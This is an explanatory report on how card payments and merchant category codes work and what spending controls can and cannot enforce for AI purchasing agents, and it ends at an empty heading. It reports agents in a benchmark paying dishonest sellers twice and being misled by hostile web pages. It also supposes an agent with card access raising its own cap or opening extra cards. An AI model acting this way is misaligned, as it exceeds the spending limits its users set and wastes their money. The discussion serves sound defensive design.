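# Card limits for AI purchasing agents: merchant category codes, restricted virtual cards and what they can express

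## How a card payment works and who can refuse it

A purchasing agent is an AI system that selects goods or services and pays for them on someone's behalf. When it pays by card, the person or company behind it can set limits on the card, such as the kinds of shop where it works, the maximum amount per charge, and the date it stops working. Companies have long used such limits on employees' cards, and most cards now sold for agents reuse them. How well a limit works depends on who applies it, when in the payment they apply it, and what information they have about the purchase.

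The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) describes four parties to an ordinary Visa or Mastercard purchase: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer (the bank or institution that provides the card and approves or declines its charges) and the acquirer (the bank or processor that accepts card payments for the merchant). Visa or Mastercard, as the card network, carries messages between the acquirer and the issuer and sets the rules both follow. American Express and Discover run their own networks and also act as issuer and acquirer on them.

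Visa and Mastercard leave dealing with cardholders and shops to the banks. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), a write-up of a briefing that Mastercard officials gave to Federal Reserve analysts, reports that Mastercard neither issues cards nor signs contracts with shops. The shop's bank, called the acquirer, signs up the shop and assigns its merchant category code (MCC), a four-digit code for its main line of business that is sent with each charge. When the cardholder's bank, called the issuer, enforces a rule about categories, it therefore relies on the acquirer's description of the shop.

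Cards for AI agents often involve another company, the program manager, which runs a card product on an issuer's behalf and may approve or decline individual charges. For example, Mercury, which provides financial services to businesses, sells cards for agents and runs the app where customers set the limits, while the banks Column and Patriot Bank issue the cards.

### From the checkout to the answer

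Suppose a company tells its agent to buy a keyboard, and the agent finds one for $99 at an online shop for computer supplies. The agent enters the card number, expiry date and security code at the checkout, as a person would. The shop's payment software sends these details and the amount to a processor, which forwards them to the acquirer. The acquirer passes the request to the network, which routes it to the issuer identified by the first six to eight digits of the card number. The issuer's answer comes back the same way. This exchange, called the authorization, finishes within seconds. Mastercard's own network took 130 milliseconds on average, according to the 2012 company figures that Herbst-Murphy cites.

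Several parties can stop the purchase. The user may be able to do so before the agent has a card number. When Link, a consumer wallet from the payments company Stripe, launched its service for agents, it required a person to review each spending request before the agent received a card (Hill, *Giving agents the ability to pay*). At the checkout, the shop can refuse a card from a network it does not accept. Fraud checks then run at various points in the payment process, and any of them can stop the purchase.

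These early refusals may go unrecorded. Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, a guide for companies that issue cards through Stripe, explains that a request may fail before any information about it reaches Stripe, in which case the customer gets no notice and no log entry. A log of an agent's declined charges is therefore likely to omit some of the purchases it tried to make.

When the request reaches the issuer's side, Stripe runs its checks in a fixed order. It checks that the account holds enough money, that the card is active and that the customer's spending rules allow the charge. It can also refuse because the security code is wrong or because it suspects fraud. If the request passes, Stripe can send it to a server run by the customer, often a program manager, and that server has two seconds to approve or decline. If the customer has no such server, Stripe approves the request by default.

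If the customer's server misses the two-second deadline, Stripe approves or declines the charge according to a setting the customer chose beforehand. If Stripe itself fails to answer, the network can decide in its place, but only for customers who have arranged this and left instructions in advance. Stripe tells customers to treat an approval from the network as valid even if Stripe had declined the request, because the merchant may still collect the money. A company that puts its most careful rule on its own server therefore also needs to know what happens when that server is down.

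### Clearing and settlement

Approval reserves the $99 without moving it. Stripe deducts the amount from the customer's available balance and holds it until the shop claims it, cancels the sale or lets the approval lapse. The shop sends its approved sales to its acquirer in a batch, typically at least once a day. The acquirer submits them for clearing, in which the network sorts the sales by issuer, sends each issuer the details and calculates what each bank owes or is owed. The banks then transfer the money to one another, which is called settlement. According to the Congressional Research Service, clearing and settlement together take one to three business days. The shop may be paid sooner because its bank often advances the money.

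(Where a cardholder enters a PIN, authorization and clearing can travel in a single message. Online purchases ordinarily use two.)

Clearing matters to anyone setting limits because it leaves little room to refuse a payment. Herbst-Murphy reports that the issuer must honor a transaction if the merchant and its acquirer meet the deadlines in Mastercard's rules. Stripe says that a merchant's claim on an approved authorization always succeeds on its own cards. A user who freezes a card an hour after the agent has bought the wrong thing therefore blocks later purchases but still pays for that one. The clearing message also contains the final amount, which can exceed the amount the issuer approved. Once a charge has cleared, the cardholder can only dispute it, and Stripe's customers have 110 days from clearing to do so.

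### What a card rule can test

The authorization request describes the seller and the price. The sample request that accompanies Stripe's *Issuing for agents* lists the merchant as Acme Supplies of San Francisco, the category code as 5045 (computer equipment) and the amount as $99, but it doesn't name the goods. If the agent had spent $99 at the same shop on a games console or a gift card, those details would have been the same, so a rule based on them could not have distinguished the purchases.

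Visa has made the same point about its own network. In September 2022 the International Organization for Standardization approved a new category code for gun and ammunition shops, and gun-control advocates hoped that banks would use it to flag suspicious buying. Visa responded that it has no data on which products customers buy, as Bloomberg's *Visa warns merchant codes won’t show customer gun purchases* (2022) reports. Visa added in its own statement that this is true whichever code a merchant carries. Visa opposed this use of the codes, so it had a motive to stress their limits, but Stripe's sample request, written for a different purpose, is consistent with what Visa said.

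When someone pays with an ordinary card at an ordinary shop, the issuer normally receives no list of goods. There are exceptions. Herbst-Murphy mentions prepaid cards for American health accounts, on which an extra check verifies that the purchase qualifies under the tax rules. Stripe's fleet cards supply some details about fuel, though some of these arrive only after the driver has filled the tank.

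The company that wanted a keyboard must therefore restate its wish in terms that an issuer or program manager can test. These are the usual controls:

- A category list allows or blocks charges according to the merchant's category code, so that a card for booking travel might work only at airlines and hotels.
- A merchant lock confines the card to one identified merchant.
- A country list allows or blocks charges according to the merchant's country.
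- A per-charge cap sets the largest amount that the issuer will approve in one request.
- A velocity limit caps the number of charges, or their total value, within a period such as a day or a month.
- An expiry ends the card's use for new purchases after a set date or span of time.
- Single use closes the card after one counted payment.

The checks work in combination. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, automatically declines a charge that fails any one of them, according to its *Virtual cards for AI agents* (2026). For the keyboard, a company might choose a single-use card that works only at computer shops and has a $110 cap. This approximates the instruction fairly well, but it would still allow the games console.

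Ramp recommends setting cards to expire so that forgotten recurring tasks don't keep spending. This works if the provider deactivates the card after a set time. The card number's own expiry date is a weaker control. Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards until the customer cancels the card or deactivates the cardholder, so a subscription that an agent has abandoned can keep charging the card after that date.

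### Why agents get cards of their own

Some companies give their agent a card number they already use. Oobit's *Agentic Payments* describes a founder's personal card, written into a configuration file, as the most common arrangement. Oobit sells cards for agents and benefits from making this arrangement look reckless, but the practice itself is plausible. The usual replacement is a virtual card, which is a card number without a physical card. It is linked to an account and usually has its own limits.

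The simplest reason to use a card is that shops already accept it. Sellers are still adopting payment protocols designed for software, and Hill argues that in the meantime agents have to work with the payment options in use today. An agent with a virtual card can pay through an ordinary browser checkout. According to Mercury's *Agent cards*, the company's cards for agents work anywhere online that accepts Mastercard, and the shop does not have to change anything.

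A second advantage is that the issuer applies a card limit outside the model, regardless of the model's reasoning. An instruction such as "spend no more than $100" works only if the model follows it, and a mistaken inference or a dishonest web page may be enough to make the model break it. Mercury requires a person to create the agent's card in the app and does not let the agent raise the card's limit or unfreeze it. This protection depends on keeping the agent away from the settings, because a limit that the agent can edit is hardly better than an instruction.

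How much this matters depends on how models behave with money, which recent measurements show varies widely. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 models the same 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks. Nine models fell for at least one seller's trap, and when a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine such requests, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, paid all nine. The study used tiny sums in a digital currency and scored one run per model and task, and Chen, Hsieh and Fu work for a company that operates a gateway for agents. It is still decent evidence that users can't assume a recent model has good judgment.

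Card limits cap how much a bad decision can cost but do much less to improve the decision, as one published example from the same benchmark illustrates. The budget was $0.024. Sonnet paid a seller twice for the same filing and spent $0.013 in total. Opus declined the repeat charge, bought the filing elsewhere, spent $0.022 and passed. A cap set at the budget would have allowed both agents' purchases. A merchant lock on the first seller would have allowed the duplicate charge and blocked the correct purchase.

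A separate card is also easier to withdraw. Ramp points out that a company can revoke an agent's card without disturbing its other means of payment, whereas canceling a shared number interrupts every subscription that depends on it. A separate card with a low limit also reduces the damage from theft. Mercury cautions that once an agent retrieves a card number, the number is stored wherever the agent runs, including the AI provider's platform, and the customer and that provider are then responsible for protecting it. Mastercard says that fraud rates on virtual cards are less than one-fifth of those on other cards. But Mastercard sells virtual-card services, and companies probably use the two kinds of card for different purchases, so the card alone may not account for the whole gap.

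Customers also have reason to restrict an agent's card because they are responsible for what it buys. Mercury holds a business responsible for its agent's purchases as it would for an employee's. The business can still dispute charges as usual, and theft by an outsider goes through the standard fraud process, but the business is responsible if its agent buys the wrong thing from an honest shop.

Companies were giving AI agents ordinary virtual cards before anyone sold cards designed for them. When Mercury introduced its agent cards in August 2026, its chief executive, Immad Akhund, said customers had already been doing this by hand, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards*. Corpay, a business-payments company, had announced its version in late July, according to Bacudo (2026) in *Corpay launches Agent Card for AI business payments*. Around November, the payments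 company Sunrate launched a card with controls on category, amount, currency, geography and period of validity, according to The Paypers' *Sunrate launches Agentic Card for AI agents*. At about the same time, Cardless, which runs credit-card programs for other brands, extended the idea to consumers. The Paypers' *Cardless launches Cardless AI for credit cards* describes cardholders giving an agent its own virtual card with a spending limit.

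Oobit estimates that about 400,000 of some 20 million AI agents were paying by card by the first quarter of 2026, four times as many as a quarter earlier. Because Oobit is a vendor and based the estimate partly on its own research, the figure is more reliable as a sign of rapid growth from a small base than as a count.

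## Turning a shopping instruction into card settings

Suppose an office manager tells a purchasing agent, "Order two toner cartridges for the office printer, under $150 including shipping, from an office-supply shop, this week." The request specifies a product, a quantity, a maximum total, a type of seller, a deadline and a purpose. It also implies the office wants only one order.

| Part of the request | Closest card setting | How well the setting expresses it |
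|---|---|---|
| Product: toner cartridges | None | Not at all |
| Quantity: two | None (a payment count counts charges, not items) | Not at all |
| Total: under $150 with shipping | A cap of $149.99 on all the card's spending | Exactly at approval, but the final charge can be higher |
| Seller: an office-supply shop | A list of allowed merchant categories | Roughly |
| Deadline: this week | A date after which the card stops working | Exactly for placing the order, not at all for delivery |
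| Purpose: for the office printer | None (a label on the card only records it) | Not at all |
| One order (implied) | A payment count of one | Roughly, because a shop may charge for one order in two parts |

The total is the part of the instruction that a card setting can express best. The amount a shop sends for approval normally includes shipping and tax, so a cap catches costs that an agent may overlook when it compares list prices. If two cartridges are listed at $139 together and shipping is $14, the total is $153 and the issuer declines the charge. "Under $150" means a cap of $149.99, which Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* allows because customers enter limits in cents. Privacy's *Cards* says that the company, which sells virtual cards, accepts only whole dollars. The manager would have to choose between $149, which stops an order at $149.50, and $150, which lets through an order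 at exactly $150. Stripe warns that tips and fees added later can push spending over the limit.

The type of seller takes more interpretation. Stripe's *The Card object* lists two categories that fit "office-supply shop": one for stationery, office and school supply stores, and one for office supplies and printing and writing paper. But a business that sells toner might also appear under photocopy supplies, computers and peripherals, electronics, marketplaces or wholesale clubs. Stripe labels businesses that fit no specific category "miscellaneous", according to its *Issuing merchant categories*. The manager has to decide whether "office-supply shop" was a strict requirement or just meant any ordinary shop that sells toner. Even a carefully chosen list of categories depends on the acquirer having given the shop the right code.

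If "this week" is the deadline for placing the order, a date limit on the card can express it. Visa's *Advanced Card Controls* describes a supplier-payment system in which every virtual card must have a maximum amount and validity dates. U.S. Bank lets a customer set an end date for a spending limit and restrict the days of the week on which a card works. Meow, which provides accounts and cards to businesses, lets a customer set a card's lifetime in minutes (the example in Meow's *Create Card* uses 60). Stripe's spending controls include no end date, so someone has to cancel the card. These settings can't ensure that the parcel arrives by Friday, so if the printer is about to run dry, the agent has to check the delivery estimate itself.

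The issuer cannot check the product or the quantity. Ramp's *Agentic Purchase*, a set of instructions for agents that buy through Ramp, gives an example of the result. Some shops keep items in a customer's basket between visits and charge for them along with the new ones. If the cartridges cost $120 and an old $20 box of pens is still in the basket, the $140 charge is within every limit on the card. Ramp tells the agent to check the basket before it requests card details, and that check is the only protection in this case.

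Some providers let users write down the purpose. Meow's request form has a task description field, where the manager could enter the whole toner request. In the sample reply, however, Meow returns the description as metadata and lists the spending limit, single use and expiry time as controls. The description may help someone review the charge later, but Meow doesn't document any effect on approvals.

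### False declines and leakage

Each of these translations can fail in two ways. The settings can block a purchase the user wanted, which is a false decline, or allow one the user meant to block, which is leakage.

Both definitions depend on what the user wanted, so an issuer can apply a rule correctly and still make either error. Suppose the toner card works only in Stripe's two office-supply categories, with a $149.99 cap. If a suitable shop is coded as a computer equipment seller, Stripe blocks the toner purchase, which is a false decline. If the agent spends $60 on a gift card at a stationer with an office-supply code, Stripe approves the charge, which is leakage.

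The false-decline rate is the share of wanted purchases that the issuer refuses, and the leakage rate is the share of unwanted purchases that it approves. Either rate means little alone, because a frozen card has no leakage and an unrestricted card has no false declines caused by restrictions. Changing a category list usually lowers one rate and raises the other. Adding computer shops to the toner card's list would allow some toner orders that are now refused, but it would also allow the purchase of a games console.

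Caps limit the cost of leakage more than its frequency. Meow's *Corporate Cards for AI Agents* (2026) describes a typical card for a software subscription as one that works only at software sellers and has a limit of $5,000 a month. If the subscription costs $50 a month, the agent could spend another $4,950 on unwanted software without being declined. The category list is reasonable, but the cap is too far above the expected price to prevent much unwanted spending.

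False declines may disrupt an agent more than an employee. As PYMNTS points out, a person can ask for an exception, whereas an agent's card simply declines. Privacy offers a partial remedy on its category cards, which each work only within one preset group of merchants. When a card is declined at a shop outside its group, the customer can click a button in the transaction record or notification email to allow the next attempt, according to Privacy's *Category-Locked Cards*. This works if someone reads the email before the deadline. The preset groups can also be too broad. "Health & Wellness" includes pharmacies, dentists, spas and hairdressers, so a card opened for prescriptions will also pay for a haircut.

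### How the settings combine

A card usually has several limits at once, and the effect of one can depend on the others. Stripe documents these rules for its own cards:

- An allow list blocks every category that is not on it. A block list allows every category that is not on it. A card cannot have both.
- A spending limit can cover selected categories, but it does not block any other category.
- When limits overlap, the strictest applies. If a cardholder may spend $100 per charge and the card allows $50, Stripe declines anything above $50.
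- A new card on which the customer sets no spending limits gets a limit of $500 a day.
- Every authorization has a ceiling of $10,000. Customers can't adjust this ceiling themselves, though Stripe's support staff can remove it, along with the $500 default.

Meow likewise applies the tighter limit when a card and its account have different ones.

A spending limit on one merchant category doesn't block purchases in other categories. If the manager sets only a limit of $149.99 a week at office-supply shops, Stripe will enforce it there but leave jewelers and electronics shops open. The $500 default probably won't help, because Stripe says it applies only when the customer has set no spending limits. Under a literal reading of the rules, the agent could spend up to $10,000 in one charge at a jeweler if the account held the money. To restrict the agent to office-supply shops, the manager also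 needs an allow list.

Replacing a card does not restore the part of its budget already spent, because Stripe carries the old card's limits over to the replacement. A new card has its own limits, however, so an agent could multiply its budget by creating more cards. The customer can prevent this by setting a limit on the cardholder, which covers all of that cardholder's cards. But Stripe also lets customers with the necessary access ask an agent to create both cards and cardholders. An agent with that access could create a second cardholder, so a manager who relies on a cardholder limit should withhold that access.

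Stripe's date-based limits reset at midnight UTC, which is 5 p.m. in Los Angeles in summer. An agent there with the default $500 daily limit could spend $500 at 4:30 p.m. and another $500 at 5:30 p.m. A weekly limit also doesn't set a deadline, since an agent that keeps running can buy more toner when the next week begins.

Privacy's documentation defines its monthly limit in two incompatible ways. *Create card* describes a limit on spending since the same date in the previous month. *How to Integrate the Privacy API Into Your Agentic Workflow* (2026) describes a total that resets each calendar month, which would let an agent spend the full amount on October 31 and again on November 1. Customers who need to know which definition applies can ask Privacy or test the limit with small charges.

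### Why a cap on each charge is not enough

Suppose the manager chooses the right categories and caps each charge at $149.99. The agent orders the cartridges for $138. The confirmation page fails to load, so the agent wrongly concludes that the order failed and places it again. The issuer approves both charges because each is under the cap, and the office pays $276 for four cartridges. A third order would also go through. Privacy says its per-transaction limit allows any number of charges if each is under the limit.

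On Stripe, adding this cap may loosen the card. A new card has a default limit of $500 a day, but as Stripe words it, that default no longer applies if the manager sets only the per-charge cap. The agent could then make four charges at the cap in a day, totaling $599.96, and keep going until the account runs out of money.

One fix is to cap the card's total spending. Privacy offers a limit that covers a card's whole life, and setting it at $149 would block the second $138 order. But if the cartridges cost $70, two orders would total $140 and both would go through. A lifetime cap stops an exact duplicate only when the order costs more than half the cap.

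The other fix is to limit the number of payments, which works at any price. Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls* describes a setting that cancels a virtual card after a chosen number of payments. Declined charges don't count, and neither do approvals of $1 or less that a shop uses to check the card and never collects. With a limit of one payment, Stripe declines the duplicate toner order whether it costs $138 or $70.

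But if the shop ships the cartridges separately and requests a new approval for each, Stripe also declines the charge for the second cartridge, which the manager wanted. A count of two would allow that charge, but it would also allow a duplicate order. For toner, a count of one is probably better, because it's easier to arrange payment for a missing cartridge than to return two unwanted ones.

On Stripe, the closest card allows the two office-supply categories, caps each charge at $149.99 and closes after one payment. Someone also has to cancel it at the end of the week if the agent hasn't used it. The agent could still use this card to buy the wrong cartridges.

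### What the agent cards of 2026 let users set

Providers differ in how much of that configuration they offer. The entries for Corpay and Sunrate are based on press coverage of their launches, which is weaker evidence than the manuals and help pages used for the other four.

| Card | Categories | Single merchant | Amount | Count or end date | Who creates cards or sets limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
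| Stripe | Allow list or block list | Merchant-ID control in private preview | Per charge or per period | Payment count | The customer, or an agent with access to create cards |
| Mercury | None described | None described | Per day, week or month | None described | People only |
| Ramp Agent Card | Rules on the company's fund, plus 13 codes that Ramp always blocks | Yes | The requested amount, within the fund's limit | First authorization or 12 hours | The agent requests a card, and the company sets the fund's rules |
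| Privacy | Preset groups, on category cards only | Yes | Per charge, month, year or lifetime | Single use | The customer, or an agent with the right tools |
| Corpay | Not itemized | Not itemized | Not itemized | Not itemized | Approved agents create cards within the company's controls |
| Sunrate | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Validity period | Authorized agents create cards within the company's rules |

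Mercury's settings are the coarsest of the four with detailed documentation. A Mercury card for the toner could have a weekly limit of $149.99, but it would work at any type of shop, and the limit would renew the following week unless someone froze the card. Mercury's strength is that only people can change the limit.

Privacy has finer settings but can give the agent more power over them. Anthropic's *Privacy.com*, a directory entry for a connector between Privacy and the AI model Claude, lists tools for creating a card, unpausing it and changing its spending limit. An agent with all of these could raise its own cap or open another card. Privacy's sample workflow is safer in this respect, because separate software creates the card and the agent only reads the details. Privacy's API has no category-locked card type, so a developer who creates cards through it can't choose one of the preset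 groups.

Ramp's agent card looks like the closest match for the toner order, since it works once, at one merchant, up to a stated amount. However, the agent supplies the merchant and the amount when it requests the card details, so the card enforces the agent's reading of the request. If the agent has picked the wrong cartridges at $145, it gets a card for $145 at the shop that sells them. Ramp's instructions tell the agent to get the user's confirmation first, but this works only if the agent follows them. The company's own limits are on the fund, the budget the card draws on, and a fund with no listed merchants or categories restricts neither.

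The cap on a Ramp agent card is also exact to the cent. If the agent requests $138 and unexpected tax brings the total to $147, the card network declines the purchase even though it is under the manager's $150 limit. The agent then has to request new card details for the higher amount. Ramp's instructions require it to ask the user again only if the new total is more than about 10 percent above the original. Ten percent above $138 is $151.80, so this rule alone would let the agent exceed the manager's limit without asking. A fund with $149.99 in it would prevent that.

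Ramp also blocks 13 merchant category codes regardless of the company's own rules, including those for pharmacies, game downloads, securities dealers and gambling. This does not affect the toner order, but an agent that tries to buy a first-aid kit from a pharmacy will have a legitimate purchase declined. Ramp's agent card does not yet support recurring charges, which prevents an agent from leaving a subscription running but also means the company cannot use the card for subscriptions it wants. Nor does the card yet support 3D Secure, an extra identity check that affects online payments in Britain and much of Europe.

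The coverage of Corpay gives a buyer few details to compare. Bacudo reports that Agent Card works within the controls Corpay already applies to virtual cards. The Paypers adds that Agent Card includes "spend intent authorisation" but doesn't explain what Corpay compares with the intent. A company considering the product would have to ask whether it is a category, a merchant, an amount or something else. Sunrate's category, amount and date controls could approximate the toner request. The Paypers also reports that Sunrate uses AI to monitor spending against the company's rules and to pass higher-risk payments to a person, but the article doesn't give the criteria for higher risk.

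These limits apply only when the agent pays by card. Ramp is giving some customers early access to a wallet for x402, a payment method in which a seller's server answers a request with a demand for payment. The wallet holds its own money, and Ramp's *Payments* says card and fund controls do not necessarily apply to it. If the toner agent has access to one, the $149.99 limit does not protect the money there, and the manager should keep no more in it than the office can afford to lose.

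## Choosing allowed categories: how merchants get their codes and how often the codes are wrong

The office manager's toner card works only at shops with one of two office-supply codes, so whether it can buy the toner depends on which code the shop's acquirer chose, perhaps years ago and without considering spending limits.

### Where the codes come from

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines merchant category codes in ISO 18245. The current edition, ISO's *Retail financial services* (2023), classifies merchants by type of business, trade or service. A maintenance agency keeps the codes in a separate list and handles requests to add, change or delete them. The card networks, which have their own lists, require the use of codes, but the standard does not.

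Visa (2025) publishes its list of codes and the rules for assigning them in the *Merchant Data Standards Manual*. It drew the codes from ISO's list and from the Standard Industrial Classification, an older American system for sorting businesses into industries, then merged some industries and added categories for travel companies and direct marketing. The newest available edition, from October 2025, circulates as an unofficial web copy, but its assignment rules are nearly identical to those in the April edition on Visa's own site. A later edition may exist, because the *CS MNR 26 Release Notes*, which the payment processor DECTA wrote for its clients, mention further new Visa codes for 2026.

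Some codes identify a single company or brand. In October 2025 Visa added codes for the hotel brands Moxy and JW Marriott, among others, and for the airline Air Baltic. A hotel or airline with its own code must use it for all its core business. A card that allows only the generic hotel code, 7011, would therefore decline payment for a room at a Moxy once the hotel's acquirer adopts the new code. Airline codes can be too broad, since they cover bag fees, upgrades and purchases on board as well as tickets.

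### How an acquirer chooses a code

When a shop signs up to take cards, it describes its business and the acquirer picks the code that fits best. The usual ways to check the description are to crawl the shop's website, buy something from the shop or visit it, according to *Merchant Category Identification Using Credit Card Transactions* (Yeh, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, who worked at Visa, say cost and privacy concerns make these methods impractical on a large scale.

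Visa's basic rule is that the code should describe the shop's main business, measured by annual sales. In Visa's example, a shop sells books, stationery, newspapers and CDs. If books account for most of its sales, the shop belongs under the bookshop code, 5942, and a box of envelopes bought there has that code too. Similarly, a shop that sells $600,000 of computers and $400,000 of toner a year belongs in a computer category, so the toner card would be declined there even for cartridges.

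A shop with several lines of business may instead use a code for each. In another of Visa's examples, a website that sells mostly shoes and some luggage must use the shoe-shop code and may add the luggage code. If the owner splits it into two websites with separate checkouts, the owner must use both codes. So two businesses with the same goods and sales can correctly have different codes.

Visa's rules also leave room for disagreement about when businesses that share a building need separate codes. One passage requires separate codes if the businesses have different names, distinct areas or separate tills, but another requires them only if all three conditions hold. A print counter inside a stationer's shop, with its own till but not its own name, could therefore have its own code under the first passage and the stationer's under the second.

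Visa requires a particular code for some kinds of sale, whatever else the merchant sells. A filling station uses 5542 at the pump and 5541 at the indoor till, where customers can pay for fuel or snacks. Similar rules cover cash machines, foreign currency, gambling and online sales of medicines.

Codes for direct marketing and wholesale clubs describe how a merchant sells rather than what it sells. A catalog dealer gets a direct-marketing code whether it sells toner or vitamins. Visa permits "miscellaneous" codes, most of which end in 99, only when no specific code fits.

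### Correct, outdated and conflicting codes

Even a correct code may be too broad for the user's purpose. The keyboard card, for example, would also pay for a games console. *Synthesizing Credit Card Transactions* (2019), which describes a simulation of shoppers and about 16 million merchant locations, notes that people can buy most goods under many different codes. In the simulation, Walmart has the department-store code, 5311, and Apple has the computer code, 5045.

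Other codes are wrong because an acquirer chose carelessly or never went back to check. Visa strongly recommends periodic reviews but does not say how often. In Digital Transactions' *Miscoded Merchants Can Be a Seven-Figure Mistake*, two employees of G2, a company that sells merchant monitoring, say that merchants that could fit several codes often end up in a miscellaneous one. They also mention businesses that outgrow their codes, such as a restaurant that starts to sell alcohol. (Some merchants misdescribe themselves on purpose, which is a separate problem.)

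A code can also become outdated because the list changes. For example, the April 2024 edition of Visa's manual lists the code for gun shops as new (Visa, 2024). A gun shop that signed up earlier may still have its old code if its acquirer never reviewed its file again.

The same shop may also have different codes on different networks. Visa's rules apply only to Visa payments, ISO's standard is optional, and American Express acts as acquirer on its own network, so two companies may have classified the same shop independently. I found no count of how often their codes differ. A code on a Visa charge is good evidence of the shop's code on later Visa charges, but weaker evidence of its code on any other network.

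### How often the codes are wrong

G2 employees write that, in their experience, nearly half the codes in an average merchant portfolio are missing or should be more specific. They don't describe a sample or a method for deciding which code was right, and they don't separate missing codes from vague ones. G2 also sells a service to fix the problem, and the acquirers that hire it may have worse records than others. The figure counts merchants, not purchases. Large retailers probably have more accurate codes than small ones, so the share of spending under a wrong code is probably lower.

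Audits of American government purchase cards look like a better source, since the inspectors general who conduct them have no monitoring service to sell. The *Purchase Card Initiative Report* (2018) from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, combines reviews by 20 offices. The inspectors selected 1,255 high-risk transactions and found that 501 (40 percent) broke purchasing policy. The breaches included split purchases, payment of sales tax, unauthorized merchants, and prohibited or questionable category codes. Government Executive (2018) reports that the inspectors found 277 purchases from blocked categories, which can include restaurants and bowling alleys.

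Neither count measures miscoding. The inspectors chose transactions that looked risky, so the sample doesn't represent ordinary card use. They also counted breaches of spending policy, not codes that misdescribed the shop. The 277 purchases went through even though employees lacked the approval they needed to buy in those categories. A company with a written list of banned categories should therefore check that its issuer enforces the list.

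A 2016 audit of the Interior Department's cards recommended that the department verify the accuracy of category codes, according to the General Services Administration (GSA), which administers the government's card program. The recommendation suggests the auditors doubted the codes, but it doesn't show how many were wrong.

Yeh and colleagues used 30 months of transactions at 71,668 merchants in 56 categories to try to predict each merchant's category from its daily sales and the customers it shared with other merchants. A basic statistical model matched the recorded category for about 55 percent of merchants, and the researchers' own models did better. Their data might have supported an estimate of how often the codes are wrong, but they assumed the recorded categories were true and trained their models on them. The 45 percent that didn't match is therefore not an error rate for the codes,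 since a mismatch may just mean that the model's prediction was wrong.

There appears to be no independent estimate of how often codes are wrong, and G2's figure is too poorly documented to substitute for one. Accuracy probably also varies with how much an acquirer could lose over a wrong code. G2 reports seven-figure penalties for acquirers with miscoded merchants, but the Visa program it describes concentrates on high-risk trades such as pharmacies and adult content. An acquirer risks much less by listing a toner dealer as an electronics shop.

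### Codes under which a shop might sell toner

An office that wants to buy toner has at least 11 plausible codes to consider.

| Code | Category | Likely toner seller |
|---|---|---|
| 5943 | Stationery, office and school supply stores | An ordinary office-supply shop |
| 5111 | Stationery, office supplies, printing and writing paper | A supplier that sells mainly to businesses |
| 5044 | Photographic, photocopy and microfilm equipment and supplies | A copier dealer |
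| 5045 | Computers, peripherals and software | A computer supplier |
| 5732 | Electronics stores | A shop that also sells printers |
| 5300 | Wholesale clubs | A membership warehouse |
| 5311 | Department stores | A large general retailer |
| 5262 | Marketplaces | A platform with many sellers |
| 5942 | Book stores | A bookshop with a stationery department |
| 5964 | Direct marketing, catalog merchants | A catalog dealer |
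| 5999 | Miscellaneous and specialty retail | A specialist shop, or one with a careless acquirer |

Suppose the manager is choosing between two allow lists. The narrow list has only the two office-supply codes, 5943 and 5111. The broad list adds photocopy suppliers, computer suppliers, electronics shops, wholesale clubs, department stores and marketplaces. The percentages in the next table are illustrative assumptions.

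| Assumed share | Narrow list | Broad list |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted purchases at shops whose correct code is on the list | 60% | 95% |
| Unwanted purchases at shops whose correct code is on the list | 10% | 50% |
| Charges from those shops that have an unlisted code by mistake | 10% | 4% |
| Charges from all other shops that have a listed code by mistake | 1% | 2% |

The third row is lower for the broad list because that list still accepts some miscoded merchants, such as a computer supplier that an acquirer has listed as an electronics shop.

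With the narrow list, the issuer approves 60% × 0.90 + 40% × 0.01 = 54.4% of wanted purchases, so the false-decline rate is 45.6%. Leakage is 10% × 0.90 + 90% × 0.01 = 9.9%. The same arithmetic for the broad list gives a false-decline rate of 8.7% and leakage of 49%.

If every code were correct, the narrow list would still refuse 40% of wanted purchases and the broad list would approve 50% of unwanted ones. On these assumptions, the choice of categories matters far more than miscoding. Miscoding would matter more if half the charges from office-supply shops had an unlisted code, roughly the level G2's figure might suggest. The narrow list would then refuse 69.6% of wanted purchases, and its leakage would fall to 5.9%.

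That pattern is likely to hold for most allow lists. Most codes are not on the list, so the issuer will usually decline a purchase from a shop that has been given the wrong code by accident. With a block list, the same mistake usually leads to an approval. An allow list is therefore safer where an unwanted purchase would be expensive, although it will cause more trouble day to day.

The better list for toner depends on what each error costs. Suppose the agent attempts 100 wanted purchases and 10 unwanted ones, each false decline costs $5 in staff time, and each unwanted purchase that goes through loses $100. Errors then cost about $327 with the narrow list and about $534 with the broad one. If a false decline costs $15 because the printer sits idle, the totals are $783 for the narrow list and about $621 for the broad one. The two lists break even when a false decline costs about $10.60.

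### Setting up an allow list

A manager won't know these percentages at the start, but can replace some of the guesses with records from the card.

1. **Look up the codes.** Find a past charge from each shop the agent is likely to use, and read the category code in the card provider's transaction data. The charge should be on the same network and from the same website or branch, because a company's other outlets may have different codes. If there is no past charge, a person can make a small purchase to find out.

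2. **Start narrow.** Allow the codes that fit the purpose and that the chosen shops actually have. For toner this might mean 5943 alone. Do this while someone is available to deal with declines, and well before the office runs out of toner.

3. **Review declines and approvals.** For each decline, note the shop, its code and whether the office wanted the purchase. The provider's log may omit some failed attempts, so compare it with the agent's own record of what it tried to buy. Approved charges need checking too, because leakage never appears among the declines.

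4. **Widen one code at a time.** Suppose computer suppliers account for 15 of the 100 wanted purchases and one of the 10 unwanted ones. Ignoring miscoding, adding 5045 would prevent 15 false declines, worth $75 at $5 each, and allow one unwanted purchase that loses $100. The manager should leave 5045 off the list unless a false decline costs more than about $6.67.

5. **Don't add a wrong code to accommodate one shop.** If an office-supply shop has the miscellaneous code 5999, adding that code would also open the card to every other shop that has it. It's better to buy elsewhere, give the agent a separate card locked to that shop, or ask the shop to have its acquirer correct the code. Even a corrected code may not last, so a sudden decline at a shop that used to work is a reason to look up its code again.

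## Merchants that disguise what they sell

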